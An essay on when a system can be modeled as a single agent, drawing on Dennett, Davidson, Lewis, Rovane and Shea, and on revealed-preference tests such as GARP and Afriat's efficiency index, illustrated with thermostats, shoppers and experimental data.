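# Coherence and the single agent: partial coherence, independent parts and divided brains

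## What it means to model a system as one agent

People usually explain what someone does by treating that person as one agent. For example, they might say that a woman crossed the road because she wanted coffee and thought the café was on the other side. An agent model predicts or explains what a system does by attributing one set of beliefs and goals to it. People use agent models for pets, companies, chess programs and even boilers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. This definition leaves open how consistent an agent's choices must be and how closely its parts must work together, questions that arise even for a room with two thermostats.

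One thermostat in a room runs a heater whenever the air is below 21 °C, and another runs a cooler whenever it is above 19 °C. Between 19 °C and 21 °C, both machines run. If they are equally strong, they cancel out in that range, and the temperature drifts with the weather until it reaches an edge, beyond which only one machine runs. The room therefore settles near 19 °C in winter and near 21 °C in summer.

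A model of the system as one agent that wants 20 °C predicts the temperature to within about a degree, which is good enough for anyone sitting in the room. But it badly underestimates the electricity bill, because an agent that wanted 20 °C and knew the room was at 20 °C would switch both machines off, and in fact both are running. A model with two agents, one that wants at least 21 °C and one that wants at most 19 °C, predicts the temperature, the bill and the difference between winter and summer.

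Building engineers meet this fault in practice. Ellis (2019), in *Control Freak*, describes an air-handling unit with its heating set point at 74 °F and its cooling set point at 72 °F. Both valves open fully, and the room probably matches neither number. With both set points at 72 °F, the room holds its temperature, but heating and cooling alternately reverse each other's effects, which wastes energy and wears out the valves. A dead band, a gap between the set points in which neither heating nor cooling runs, prevents this. Old dual thermostats had a mechanical stop that kept the two adjustment arms about 4 °F apart. In newer control software, the operator picks one temperature, and the program sets heating one degree below it and cooling one degree above. A proposal published by the International Code Council would require some such stop, in hardware or software.

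### Four questions about the thermostats

The question of whether the room contains one agent or two combines four questions, which can have different answers.

Coherence is the degree to which a system's beliefs, goals and choices fit together, so that one act does not defeat the purpose of another. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, also calls this unity of purpose. In a summary posted in April 2026, Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants food and also wants his friends' good opinion. He has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. If he favours food at one moment and his friends' opinion the next, each choice undermines the other. The thermostats have the same problem between 19 °C and 21 °C, but they work coherently at colder or hotter temperatures. This is partial coherence,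 which holds in some situations, subjects or periods and fails in others. People are also partially coherent, and Shea calls substantial incoherence normal in human action.

Are the parts integrated? Integration is the degree to which a system's parts causally affect one another. It is a fact about connections, and it is easy to confuse with coherence because engineers so often add connections in order to get coherence. The two thermostats have no wire between them. They affect each other only through the air, since the heater's warmth helps to keep the cooler running. Changing the set points and the wiring separately pulls the two properties apart:

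| Set points | Link between the thermostats | What happens | Coherent? | Integrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat below 21 °C, cool above 19 °C | None | Both machines run from 19 to 21 °C | Only outside that band | Barely |
| Heat below 19 °C, cool above 21 °C | None | Neither machine runs from 19 to 21 °C | Yes | Barely |
| Heat below 19 °C, cool above 21 °C | A shared controller that keeps the set points 2 °C apart | Neither machine runs from 19 to 21 °C | Yes | Yes |
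| Heat below 21 °C, cool above 19 °C | A cable that blocks the cooler while the heater runs | The machines take turns at about 21 °C | Not once the room reaches 21 °C | Yes |

The last row is surprising because the cable lets the machines affect each other directly, yet they still waste electricity. When the room reaches 21 °C, the heater stops and the cooler starts. The air then cools slightly, and the heater comes on again. The unconnected pair in the second row wastes no electricity, because someone happened to choose sensible temperature settings.

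Whether a one-agent model is useful depends on what the person using it wants to know. Modeling a room's temperature control as "one agent that wants 20 °C" helps someone sitting in the room predict how warm it will be, but it doesn't help the person who pays the energy bill predict how much they will owe.

A system can be modeled as one agent without being a conscious subject, which is a thing that has experiences itself rather than just containing something that has them. A full lecture hall contains a lot of experience, but the hall doesn't feel anything. People who say that a room "wants" 20 °C don't mean that it feels the cold, and their model predicts just as well if it doesn't. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) argues more generally that a definition of agency should not depend on a definition of consciousness.

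A subsystem is a part of a system that an observer can describe on its own, and it is independent to the extent that its behaviour does not depend on the other parts. Each thermostat in the two-agent model is a fairly independent subsystem, because the heater keeps following its rule when the cooler is unplugged. A subagent is a subsystem that the observer models as having its own beliefs and goals. In *Animals, Agency, and Embodiment*, Schechter takes people to consist of several cognitive subsystems or agents, and asks whether the whole animal is still one agent.

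It is easy, though, to split an agent into subagents if they only have to add up to the right whole. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that any agent represented by a probability distribution can be split into as many distinct subagents as one likes, if the subagents are combined by logarithmic pooling. This rule raises each subagent's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the result to sum to one. So being able to describe a system as a committee is very weak evidence that it is more than one agent. There is a better case for counting the thermostats as two agents, because they are separate boxes on the wall and each works without the other.

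### The intentional stance

The best-known account of how agent models work is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) compares three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance predicts from the thing's material and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards where the thing falls short. The prediction is often loose but still useful. For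 example, a chess player has a great many legal moves, and the intentional stance narrows them to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

Dennett applies this even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler as soon as it "believes" that the room is warm enough. He grants that the belief is a very minimal one. The same mechanism would regulate the water level if it were attached to a water tank, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. If it also had eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs. With enough additions like these, only one reading of its internal states would make sense in practice. For Dennett, the difference between a thermostat and a person is entirely one of degree.

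*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat falls below the minimum for being an agent because it only compares the temperature with a number, without weighing what the difference matters for. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) leave the dispute open in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They study "as-if" agency, in which a system behaves as though it were an agent, whether or not it lacks some further ingredient, and this is the only sense of agency that an agent model needs.

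One worry is that everything counts as an as-if agent. Dennett raises it with the example of a lectern. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we would predict that it stays put, and it does. McGregor and colleagues proved a formal version of this point. In their framework, every system has at least one interpretation on which it acts optimally for some goal, though that interpretation may be trivial, and most systems have many. Dennett answers that the lectern's beliefs don't help us predict anything, because everyone already knew it would stay where it was and chose the beliefs to fit. An agent model has to give us some prediction that we couldn't have made more easily without it.

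Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put a number on that. They describe the same behaviour in two ways. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "below the set temperature, heat". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best available step towards it. Each side is a weighted mixture of many such descriptions, and each mixture assigns the observed behaviour a probability: call these *D* for devices and *A* for agents. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

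P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

A thermostat is a borderline case for modeling as an agent, because its mechanical rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. A strong go-playing network is a clearer case, because its mechanical description is an enormous list of weights, while "it is trying to win" is short.

Their experiments used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. Each description of the triangle is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the triangle's movements, so lower is better. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description scored 18.0 and the agent description 37.5. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description scored better, 11.3 to 18.2. In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon but turned away to another before reaching it. Describing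 it as an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than describing it as a device (64.5), but describing it as an agent that may occasionally switch goals scored best (30.3). The triangle in this run is partially coherent. Its switches make its behaviour harder to predict, but as long as they are rare, the one-agent model still predicts it better than the device model does.

The test compares an agent with a device, but it doesn't compare one agent with two. This matters for the thermostats because two agents taking turns at the controls would fit the switching run just as well. The test also assumes that somebody has already decided where the system begins and ends. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), whose title refers to a standard mathematical model of acting for a goal with incomplete information, treats that decision as a problem in its own right. If the system is the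 whole room, the candidate is one badly behaved agent, but if each thermostat is a separate system, there are two well-behaved ones.

### Patterns of behaviour or states inside

Instrumentalism about representation is the view that if an agent model predicts a system very well, the system really has the beliefs and goals in the model, because having them is just a matter of showing the right pattern of behaviour. Dennett accepts a version of this view, on which a true believer is just a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. He denies that this makes belief depend on the observer. He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares. They would miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the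 market. But Dennett thinks the pattern is incomplete when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, and that there may then be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe.

Realism about representation is the view that having beliefs and goals requires real internal states with those contents. A realist wants to find the representation and see what it does. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a standard example: the brain uses the activity of hippocampal cells that respond to particular places to build spatial representations that guide navigation. For a realist, two systems could behave alike and only one of them have beliefs, and a self-deceived person may have definite beliefs that no observer can work out from the behaviour. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, discuss Frances Egan's intermediate position, on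 which the internal states are real but what they are about depends partly on the purposes of the person explaining them. The choice between realism and instrumentalism matters here because, as Shea argues, instrumentalism has a built-in demand for coherence and realism does not.

### Two claims to test

Mosdell (2012) remarks that philosophers often assume that rational agents are unified agents. "Unified" can mean two things, and they make two separate claims.

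**A system must be highly coherent to be modelled as one agent.** Part of the support for this is mathematical. *Why Subagents?* explains that the usual justification for modelling a system as an agent is a set of theorems showing that a system either acts as if it were maximising a single measure of value or wastes resources. The overlapping thermostats waste resources every hour they spend at 20 °C.

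**One agent requires high integration.** On this view, a single set of beliefs and goals needs a single mechanism to carry it. The second row of the table counts a little against this, since two unconnected thermostats with well-chosen set points pass for one agent. So does the termite colony, an analogy that Dennett likes and *Saving the Baby* (Ismael, 2006) discusses. A colony looks organised and purposeful from outside, although no central supervisor directs the termites. But the thermostats have only one thing to control, and a colony has a modest repertoire. It is much less obvious that lucky set points could replace connections in a creature with thousands of goals that shift from minute to minute.

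Brains are the hard case for both claims. A person with an ordinary brain is the standard example of an agent, so any requirement that such a person fails is too strict. But in split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two hemispheres, and it is far from obvious how many agents remain.

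## Why attributing beliefs and goals requires some coherence

A system must be somewhat coherent before anyone can model it as one agent, but it doesn't have to be highly coherent. If its beliefs and goals have nothing to do with one another, they can't explain what it does. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that some coherence is necessary. His argument also shows that an agent needs much less than an ideal reasoner's coherence, which no human being could achieve.

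### Davidson's argument

Davidson developed the argument over several decades, in essays collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) and *Problems of Rationality* (2004). It concerns what philosophers call attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

1. An attitude is the attitude it is because of its relations to other attitudes.
2. So anyone who attributes one attitude to a system must attribute many others that fit with it, and must find most of them consistent.
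3. A system with no such consistency therefore has no attitudes to attribute.

Stephen Stich, who later became a critic of this kind of argument, gives a good example of how attitudes depend on one another in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). He describes Mrs T, an elderly woman who is losing her memory. She readily says that President McKinley was assassinated, but she can't say whether he is dead or what an assassination is. Most people hesitate to say that she still believes McKinley was assassinated. She can still produce the sentence, but she has lost the other beliefs that made it express a belief about a murder.

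Interpreters need consistency because they have to infer beliefs and wants from actions, and a single action fits many combinations of the two. Suppose a man takes an umbrella when he leaves the house. He may think it will rain and want to stay dry, or he may think that umbrellas attract rain and want to get wet. To choose between these explanations, the interpreter has to look at what else he does. If he also brings in the washing and grumbles about the clouds, the first is much more plausible. But his other actions only help if his beliefs and wants are consistent from one action to the next. The principle of charity is the working assumption that they are, and that they are mostly sensible by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thinks that interpreters cannot avoid making this assumption.

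### Where the steps could fail

The claim that attitudes depend on one another is weakest for simple representations. A neuroscientist can find out which place a cell in a rat's hippocampus responds to without asking what else the rat believes. Sprevak and Fallon (2026) note in *Intro to the Symposium* that realists about representation tend to work this way, treating whether a system has one representation as largely independent of whether it has another.

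Davidson can accept most of this. In her introduction to *Problems of Rationality*, Marcia Cavell explains that he allows that a computer can contain representations of information, and even of ends, but doesn't think this entitles us to say that the computer *has* that information or those ends. His argument is about the whole believer, which is also what an agent model describes. He also thinks that a believer must have the concept of a mistake, and that only creatures that communicate with others can have it. Someone can accept the argument from interpretation without accepting this further requirement, and so can still think that a dog has beliefs.

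A realist can also hold that a system might have attitudes even if nobody could interpret it. Perhaps a brain could contain many states with definite contents that interfere with each other so badly that nobody could make sense of its owner's behaviour. Davidson answers that we have no concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like beyond what the best interpretation gives us. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a belief is an internal state that neuroscientists might find.

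Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, disputes the claim that an interpreter has to find most of a subject's attitudes consistent. He argues that a module, a specialised part of a mind, could be so irrational that the principle of charity would fail for it. A defender of Davidson can reply that charity applies to the person, who can contain an irrational module and still make sense overall. The reply fails if the module has beliefs of its own.

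Stich raises a more damaging objection in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He argues that we understand other people because they are similar to us, whether or not they are rational. For example, a gambler who sees five reds in a row at roulette might bet on black because black is "due". We understand his bad reasoning at once because we are tempted to reason the same way. On Stich's view, we might be unable to interpret a creature just because it is so unlike us. Whether something counts as having beliefs would then depend partly on who is interpreting it.

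One reply is that an agent similar to us will also be largely coherent. The gambler wants money, believes that a winning bet on black pays out, and puts his chips on black. We can understand his one mistake, thinking that black is due, because nearly everything else he believes, wants and does fits together. If he believed that black was due and wanted to win, but bet on red, our own tendency to commit the same fallacy wouldn't help us understand him.

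Dennett makes another reply in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), using an example of Stich's. A boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter, and hands back 11 cents. Stich thinks the boy plainly has a false belief, and Dennett asks which one. The boy might think that 25 minus 12 is 11, that the lemonade costs 14 cents, or that he has just handed over 13 cents. Each belief would lead him to say or do something different next. If his behavior fits none of them, there may be no exact answer, and we should explain the error as a fault in the underlying mechanism.

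Stich is right that we don't require ideal rationality when we attribute beliefs. We understand plenty of bad reasoning, some of it because we make the same mistakes. But he hasn't described anyone who has beliefs without any coherence among them.

### What an agent model buys

Dennett's version of the argument starts from prediction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is really there in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a full list. His example is a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, while sending "ten black, ten white, repeat" takes far fewer. He then adds noise by changing some dots at random, so the short description needs a list of exceptions.

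A standard formula from information theory gives the cost of that list. If a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, the best code needs about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

bits for the exceptions, plus a short instruction for the bars.

| Dots that break the pattern | Bits for the exceptions | Bits for the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 730 | 900 |
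| 50% | 900 | 900 |

At 25% noise the bars are still easy to see, though describing the image as bars with errors saves only a little space over listing every pixel. At 50% it saves none, and the pattern is gone. If we think of an agent's lapses as the noise, an agent model can still work despite many lapses, and it gets worse gradually as they increase. No particular percentage separates agents from everything else.

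Attributing beliefs and goals to people makes their behavior much easier to predict. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that she will duck, but it would be practically impossible to predict this from the photons that reach her eye and the signals in her nerves. Dennett makes the same point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of those cells. An observer who knew what it was could predict its next move by working out the best move for White, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

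Dennett also thinks that two agent models of one person can be equally good. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a detailed picture of Ella's beliefs and desires. Both pictures predict her behavior well over the long run, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones can treat the death as noise, just as Brown did with his wrong prediction about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which picture gives her real beliefs. Davidson compares such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. The comparison doesn't fit this case, because Brown and Jones make different predictions about what Ella will do, and changing the temperature scale doesn't change a weather forecast.

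Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter version of Dennett's test, on which a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This would exclude interpretations that supply the pattern themselves, such as one that attributes beliefs to a lectern. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead treats the intentional stance as optional, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if talk of agency is useful for explaining a system, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. This follows easily if Dennett is right about what beliefs are, but a realist would still want to examine the system's internal workings.

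### How much a finite mind can manage

Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), asks how consistent a creature with a limited brain could be. The simplest way for it to check that its beliefs don't contradict each other is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. Two independent beliefs give four lines, three give eight, and *n* give 2ⁿ. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even after running for twenty billion years, it would not have finished the table for 138 beliefs.

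A person has far more than 138 beliefs. Some methods of checking consistency are much faster than truth tables on many problems, but no known method is fast on all of them. So if having beliefs required full consistency, either nobody would have beliefs or people would meet the requirement only by luck.

Cherniak proposes a minimal standard instead. An agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the useful inferences from its beliefs. It must sometimes get rid of inconsistencies. And it must do some of the things that make sense given what it believes and wants. "Some" and "sometimes" are vague, and I think they should be, because the usefulness of an agent model declines gradually, as Dennett's dots suggest.

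Limited memory also explains how a sane person can miss an obvious contradiction. Cherniak's example is Smith, who knows that a flame can ignite petrol, knows that he is holding a lit match, and doesn't want to die. He holds the match over a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty. Smith has the beliefs he needs to see the danger, but he hasn't brought them to mind together.

### Davidson's divided mind

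Smith fails to connect two things, but Davidson was more troubled by people who do connect them and still act against their own judgement. *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* gives his three conditions for this: the person acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that alternative better, all things considered.

In Davidson's *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, first published in 1982, a man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he realises that it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off and returns the branch to the path. This is odd, but he has a reason for everything he does. Suppose, though, that he also thinks going back isn't worth the trouble, believes that people should always act on their best overall judgement, and goes back anyway. His desire to move the branch is a reason to go back.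 It also causes him to ignore his principle, though it isn't a reason for doing so.

So one of his mental states has caused another without being a reason for it. This often happens between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my desire causes you to want a closer look, but it isn't your reason for wanting one. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen inside one person, if the mind contains semi-independent structures, each with its own interlocking beliefs and desires. Attitudes within a structure give reasons for one another, but an attitude in one structure can cause an attitude in another without being a reason for it. Davidson does not think that each structure has to be an agent.

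John Heil thinks Davidson's division of the mind is unnecessary. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses Heil's example of a teacher who insults a student against his better judgement. Heil's explanation is that the teacher's desire to insult the student is stronger than his low opinion of that desire would warrant. The article rejects Heil's view, but his explanation seems good enough for many cases of weak will. It doesn't help as much with self-deception, where someone believes both a thing and its opposite. Davidson needs to distinguish believing a contradiction from believing each half separately, and something has to keep the two beliefs apart.

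### Lewis's street and railway

The philosopher David Lewis gives an everyday example of beliefs kept apart in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). When he lived in Princeton, he believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees.

The three beliefs can't all be true. If the street is within 20 degrees of east–west and the railway is within 20 degrees of north–south, there are at least 50 degrees between them, and "roughly parallel" allows only 20. But any two of the beliefs are consistent. Lewis explains this by saying that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments. One fragment contained the beliefs that the street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it. Another contained the beliefs that the railway ran north–south and that the street was parallel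 to it. Different fragments guided him in different situations, and neither contained all three beliefs. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

Lewis's beliefs were partially coherent, and orderly enough that an interpreter who knew which fragment was active could predict which way he would point if someone asked for directions. An interpreter who assumed he had one consistent map would be baffled, and one who attributed all three beliefs to him at once would have to explain why he didn't notice that they conflicted.

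Andy Egan, in *Seeing and Believing* (2008), argues that a mind divided into compartments can be better than a unified one. Perception sometimes makes us believe things automatically, and some of these beliefs are false. Compartments limit the damage a false belief can do, because they stop it from immediately spreading through the whole mind.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), describe a fragmented mind with a table of what information a person can use for each task. Most people struggle to name an English word ending in "mt", but when asked whether "dreamt" is one, they say yes at once. They can use the information to check the word but not to find it. If we described them with a single list of beliefs, we would have to either include this information or leave it out, and either way we would wrongly predict how they do on one of the tasks.

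If an interpreter may add a new compartment whenever someone acts inconsistently, any behaviour will come out coherent. Like the exceptions in Dennett's pictures, each compartment has to be worth the complexity it adds. Lewis's two fragments meet this test because each explains many answers, whereas a fragment that explains only one answer just restates it.

### When a compartment becomes a second agent

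Lewis's fragments were not two agents. They shared his goals and most of his beliefs, and neither worked against the other's purposes. Once he put the three beliefs together, the conflict between them disappeared. A compartment is more plausibly a second agent if it has its own goals, uses its own beliefs to pursue them, and keeps pursuing them after the compartments share their information. The two thermostats would keep counteracting each other even if each had a perfect record of what the other was doing.

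People often fall between these cases. A smoker might throw away his cigarettes every night and buy more every morning. He knows he does this, so missing information doesn't explain it. We could predict his shopping very well by modelling him as an evening agent who wants to quit and a morning agent who wants to smoke, but he may also be one agent who keeps failing to quit.

Carol Rovane's *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) holds that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within one point of view, even if that unity is missing. If the smoker regards his two habits as a conflict that he ought to settle, he is one agent who is failing at something. If the evening and morning parts each had their own projects, and each was committed only to putting its own affairs in order, there would be two agents. Rovane accepts that one human being could contain several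 persons and that several human beings could make up one, which puts her in dispute with Christian List and Philip Pettit over groups.

Rovane's criterion explains why ordinary inconsistency doesn't divide a person into several agents. You ought to resolve contradictions among your own beliefs, but you have no duty to resolve every disagreement with your neighbour. Bayne (2000), in a review of *The Bounds of Agency*, argues that the account is circular. For Rovane, a thought is mine if I ought to take it into account when I deliberate, but the thoughts I ought to take into account are apparently the ones that are mine. Bayne also points out that a tune running through someone's head usually has no bearing on any decision, so on Rovane's account it seems to belong to nobody.

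The circularity is a serious problem for a definition of a person. It matters less to someone building an agent model, who can watch which conflicts a system tries to resolve and group its attitudes accordingly. The criterion still won't cover every agent, because a commitment to rational unity is demanding, and a dog may well act for goals without one.

### Coherence for realists

Shea's argument extends to simpler systems, because it requires mechanisms, not commitments. For an instrumentalist, having goals already requires some coherence, since a system that keeps undoing its own results doesn't show the pattern of behaviour that counts as having goals. Shea notes that biologists rely on the same requirement when they make sense of an organism's evolved traits by treating it as a rational agent.

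Realists also need some coherence to attribute beliefs and goals. Suppose a delivery robot has an accurate map and real internal representations of two goals, delivering a parcel and keeping its battery charged. It always calculates the best route to whichever goal it ranks higher. But its ranking reverses every minute, so it sets off with the parcel, turns back to the charger, and turns round again before it arrives. A realist who inspected its representations and its planning separately would find nothing wrong with either.

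Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, concludes that realist accounts of agency should include mechanisms that keep a system's goals and choices coherent, such as a fairly stable way of trading one goal off against another. In AI systems, his main subject, engineers could design these mechanisms in or produce them through training. Sprevak and Fallon conclude that realists should perhaps attribute representations to agents as a set, rather than one by one, as instrumentalists do.

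Shea also argues that a system needs these mechanisms more when it has more sophisticated ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour, because there are then more opportunities for one action to undermine another. These opportunities can grow much faster than the number of goals, since two goals make one pair that might conflict, ten make 45, and fifty make 1,225. A system that plans further ahead will catch some of its conflicts, but Shea thinks that accounts of agency should still require coherence explicitly.

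He treats the sophistication of these mechanisms as one dimension of agency, so his argument sets no minimum level for being an agent. But it moves the requirement away from how coherent a system is at any one time. People have many ways of noticing and settling conflicts but remain substantially incoherent. Similarly, Cherniak requires an agent to remove only *some* of its inconsistencies.

Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that an agent can learn from its mistakes only if it can misrepresent the world, which requires internal states whose contents affect what it does. If they are right, a system that merely happens to behave coherently could pass for an agent until its circumstances changed, and then have no way to correct its mistakes.

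## How choices are tested for one agent or several

An observer often can't see the mechanisms that keep a system's goals in order, but can watch what it chooses. In revealed preference analysis, economists take a list of someone's purchases and test whether one agent with one stable preference ordering could have made them all. If so, the choices are rationalisable. If not, economists can measure how far the choices fall short and ask whether two or more agents would explain them better.

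### A shopper who contradicts himself

Suppose apples cost €1 a kilo and bananas €2, and a man with €10 buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of bananas. The next week the prices are swapped. He has €10 again and buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of bananas.

In the first week, the second basket would have cost only €8. He could have bought it and spent the other €2 on more fruit, so if he likes more fruit, he must prefer the first basket. But in the second week, the first basket would have cost only €8, so by the same reasoning he must prefer the second, and no single ranking can put each basket above the other.

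With more purchases, the contradiction can run through a longer chain. The shopper buys A when he could have afforded B, buys B when he could have afforded C, and buys C when A was strictly cheaper. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out all such cycles, of any length. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function would have produced it. A utility function gives every basket a number, with higher numbers for better baskets. "Well-behaved" means that the number changes without jumps and rises as the basket gets bigger.

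A cycle rules out a utility function because some basket's number would have to be higher than itself. The surprising half of the theorem is that whenever there is no cycle, some utility function fits the choices. For example, suppose the man had bought 4 kilos of apples and 3 of bananas in the first week, and 3 of apples and 4 of bananas in the second. Each basket costs €10 in its own week and would have cost €11 in the other, so he could never have afforded the one he didn't buy, and there is no cycle. One utility function that fits scores each basket by the lower of its costs at the two weeks' prices. Both of his baskets score 10, and nothing he could afford in either week scores more.

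### How far from one agent?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one careless purchase is enough to fail it. In 1972 Afriat proposed a more forgiving measure, the critical cost efficiency index. It counts a chosen basket as revealed better than another only if

*e* × (cost of the chosen basket) ≥ (cost of the other basket at the same prices)

where *e* is a number between 0 and 1. When *e* is 1, this is the ordinary test. Lowering *e* throws out the comparisons in which the other basket was only slightly cheaper. The index is the highest *e* at which no forbidden cycle remains.

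For the fruit shopper, the condition is 10*e* ≥ 8. If *e* is above 0.8, each basket still ranks above the other. At exactly 0.8 the two baskets tie, which a single ranking allows, so his score is 0.8. The index measures coherence in money, so this score means that one agent could have made both purchases if he was careless enough to waste up to a fifth of his budget.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compare Afriat's index with three others. Here is how the shopper does on all four:

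| Index | What it measures | The fruit shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | The share of each budget that is left when the cycles disappear | 0.8 |
| Houtman–Maks index | The largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another | 1 of 2 |
| Money pump index | The share of his spending that a trader could take by exploiting the cycle | €4 of €20 |
| Minimum cost index | The cheapest way to break every cycle, as a share of spending | €2 of €20 |

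The trader in the third row buys each basket for €8 in the week when it is cheap and sells it to the man for €10 in the week when he wants it. The four indices can give different results for the same person, but in Chen and colleagues' data their average correlation was about 0.8.

Whether 0.8 is a good score depends on how hard the test was, and this one was very easy. A shopper who divided his money at random each week would contradict himself only if he spent less than a third of his budget on the cheaper fruit in both weeks, which happens one time in nine. His average score would be about 0.98, so the man in the example does worse than chance.

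But his choices aren't random, because he always buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive. Perhaps he thinks expensive fruit is better. He might then have stable preferences about quality, which the test misses because it only records kilos.

### What people score

A serious test needs many more purchases, at prices that vary a lot. Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran one for *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), with 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided a budget of points between a blue account and a red one. Points were usually cheaper in one account, and the prices changed at random from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, each equally likely, and paid €1 for every four points in that account. A cautious person might therefore split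 the points evenly, while a gambler might put them all in the cheaper account, and both could get a perfect score.

The average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated people whom Choi and colleagues had choose at random. Every simulated person violated GARP at least once, whereas 22.8% of the real participants never did. Another 22.4% violated it but still scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian suggested for counting someone as close enough to a utility maximiser. So most people were much more coherent than chance, but more than half fell short of even this relaxed standard.

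Young people scored about 5 percentage points higher than old people on average, and people with high incomes about 3 points higher than people with low incomes. Scoring one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after Choi and colleagues allowed for differences in income, education and other characteristics. They take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. That is plausible, but some other difference between the households could also explain the correlation.

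If coherence were a general ability, people who are consistent in one setting should be consistent in others. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers made 22 choices much like the Dutch ones, and the researchers had records of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. The average consistency scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the correlation between customers' two scores was close to zero.

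Scores on different experimental tasks were more strongly correlated. In a second group of 302 people, the score for risky choices correlated at 0.41 with the score for sharing money with a stranger and at 0.31 with the score for choosing food. Partial coherence would produce results like these, though the supermarket scores are noisier evidence. Chen and colleagues compared each person's choices with random reshufflings of those choices, and 77% of participants did clearly better than random in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. A shopper may also be buying for a family, in which case the receipts record more than one person's tastes.

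### Two selves that take turns

The fruit shopper's choices are easy to explain as those of two agents, one who loves bananas and shops in the first week and another who loves apples and shops in the second.

Any list of purchases fits a model with one self for each purchase. A contradiction takes at least two purchases, so a self that makes only one can't contradict itself.

Refuting the two-self explanation requires a third purchase. Suppose that in a third week both fruits cost €1 a kilo, and the man spends €6.40 on 3.2 kilos of each. Either of his earlier baskets would have cost €6 that week, and the new basket would have cost €9.60 in either of the earlier weeks. Every pair of purchases is therefore contradictory. If there were only two selves, one of them must have made at least two of the three purchases, so two selves can't explain them.

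Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study the same problem for choices from menus. Suppose a diner has chosen one dish from every menu a restaurant could offer. A single ordering of the dishes explains her choices if she always takes the highest-ranked dish available. No single ordering works if she picks soup from a menu of soup and salad, but picks salad when pie is added. With several orderings, each of her choices only has to be the best available dish according to one of them.

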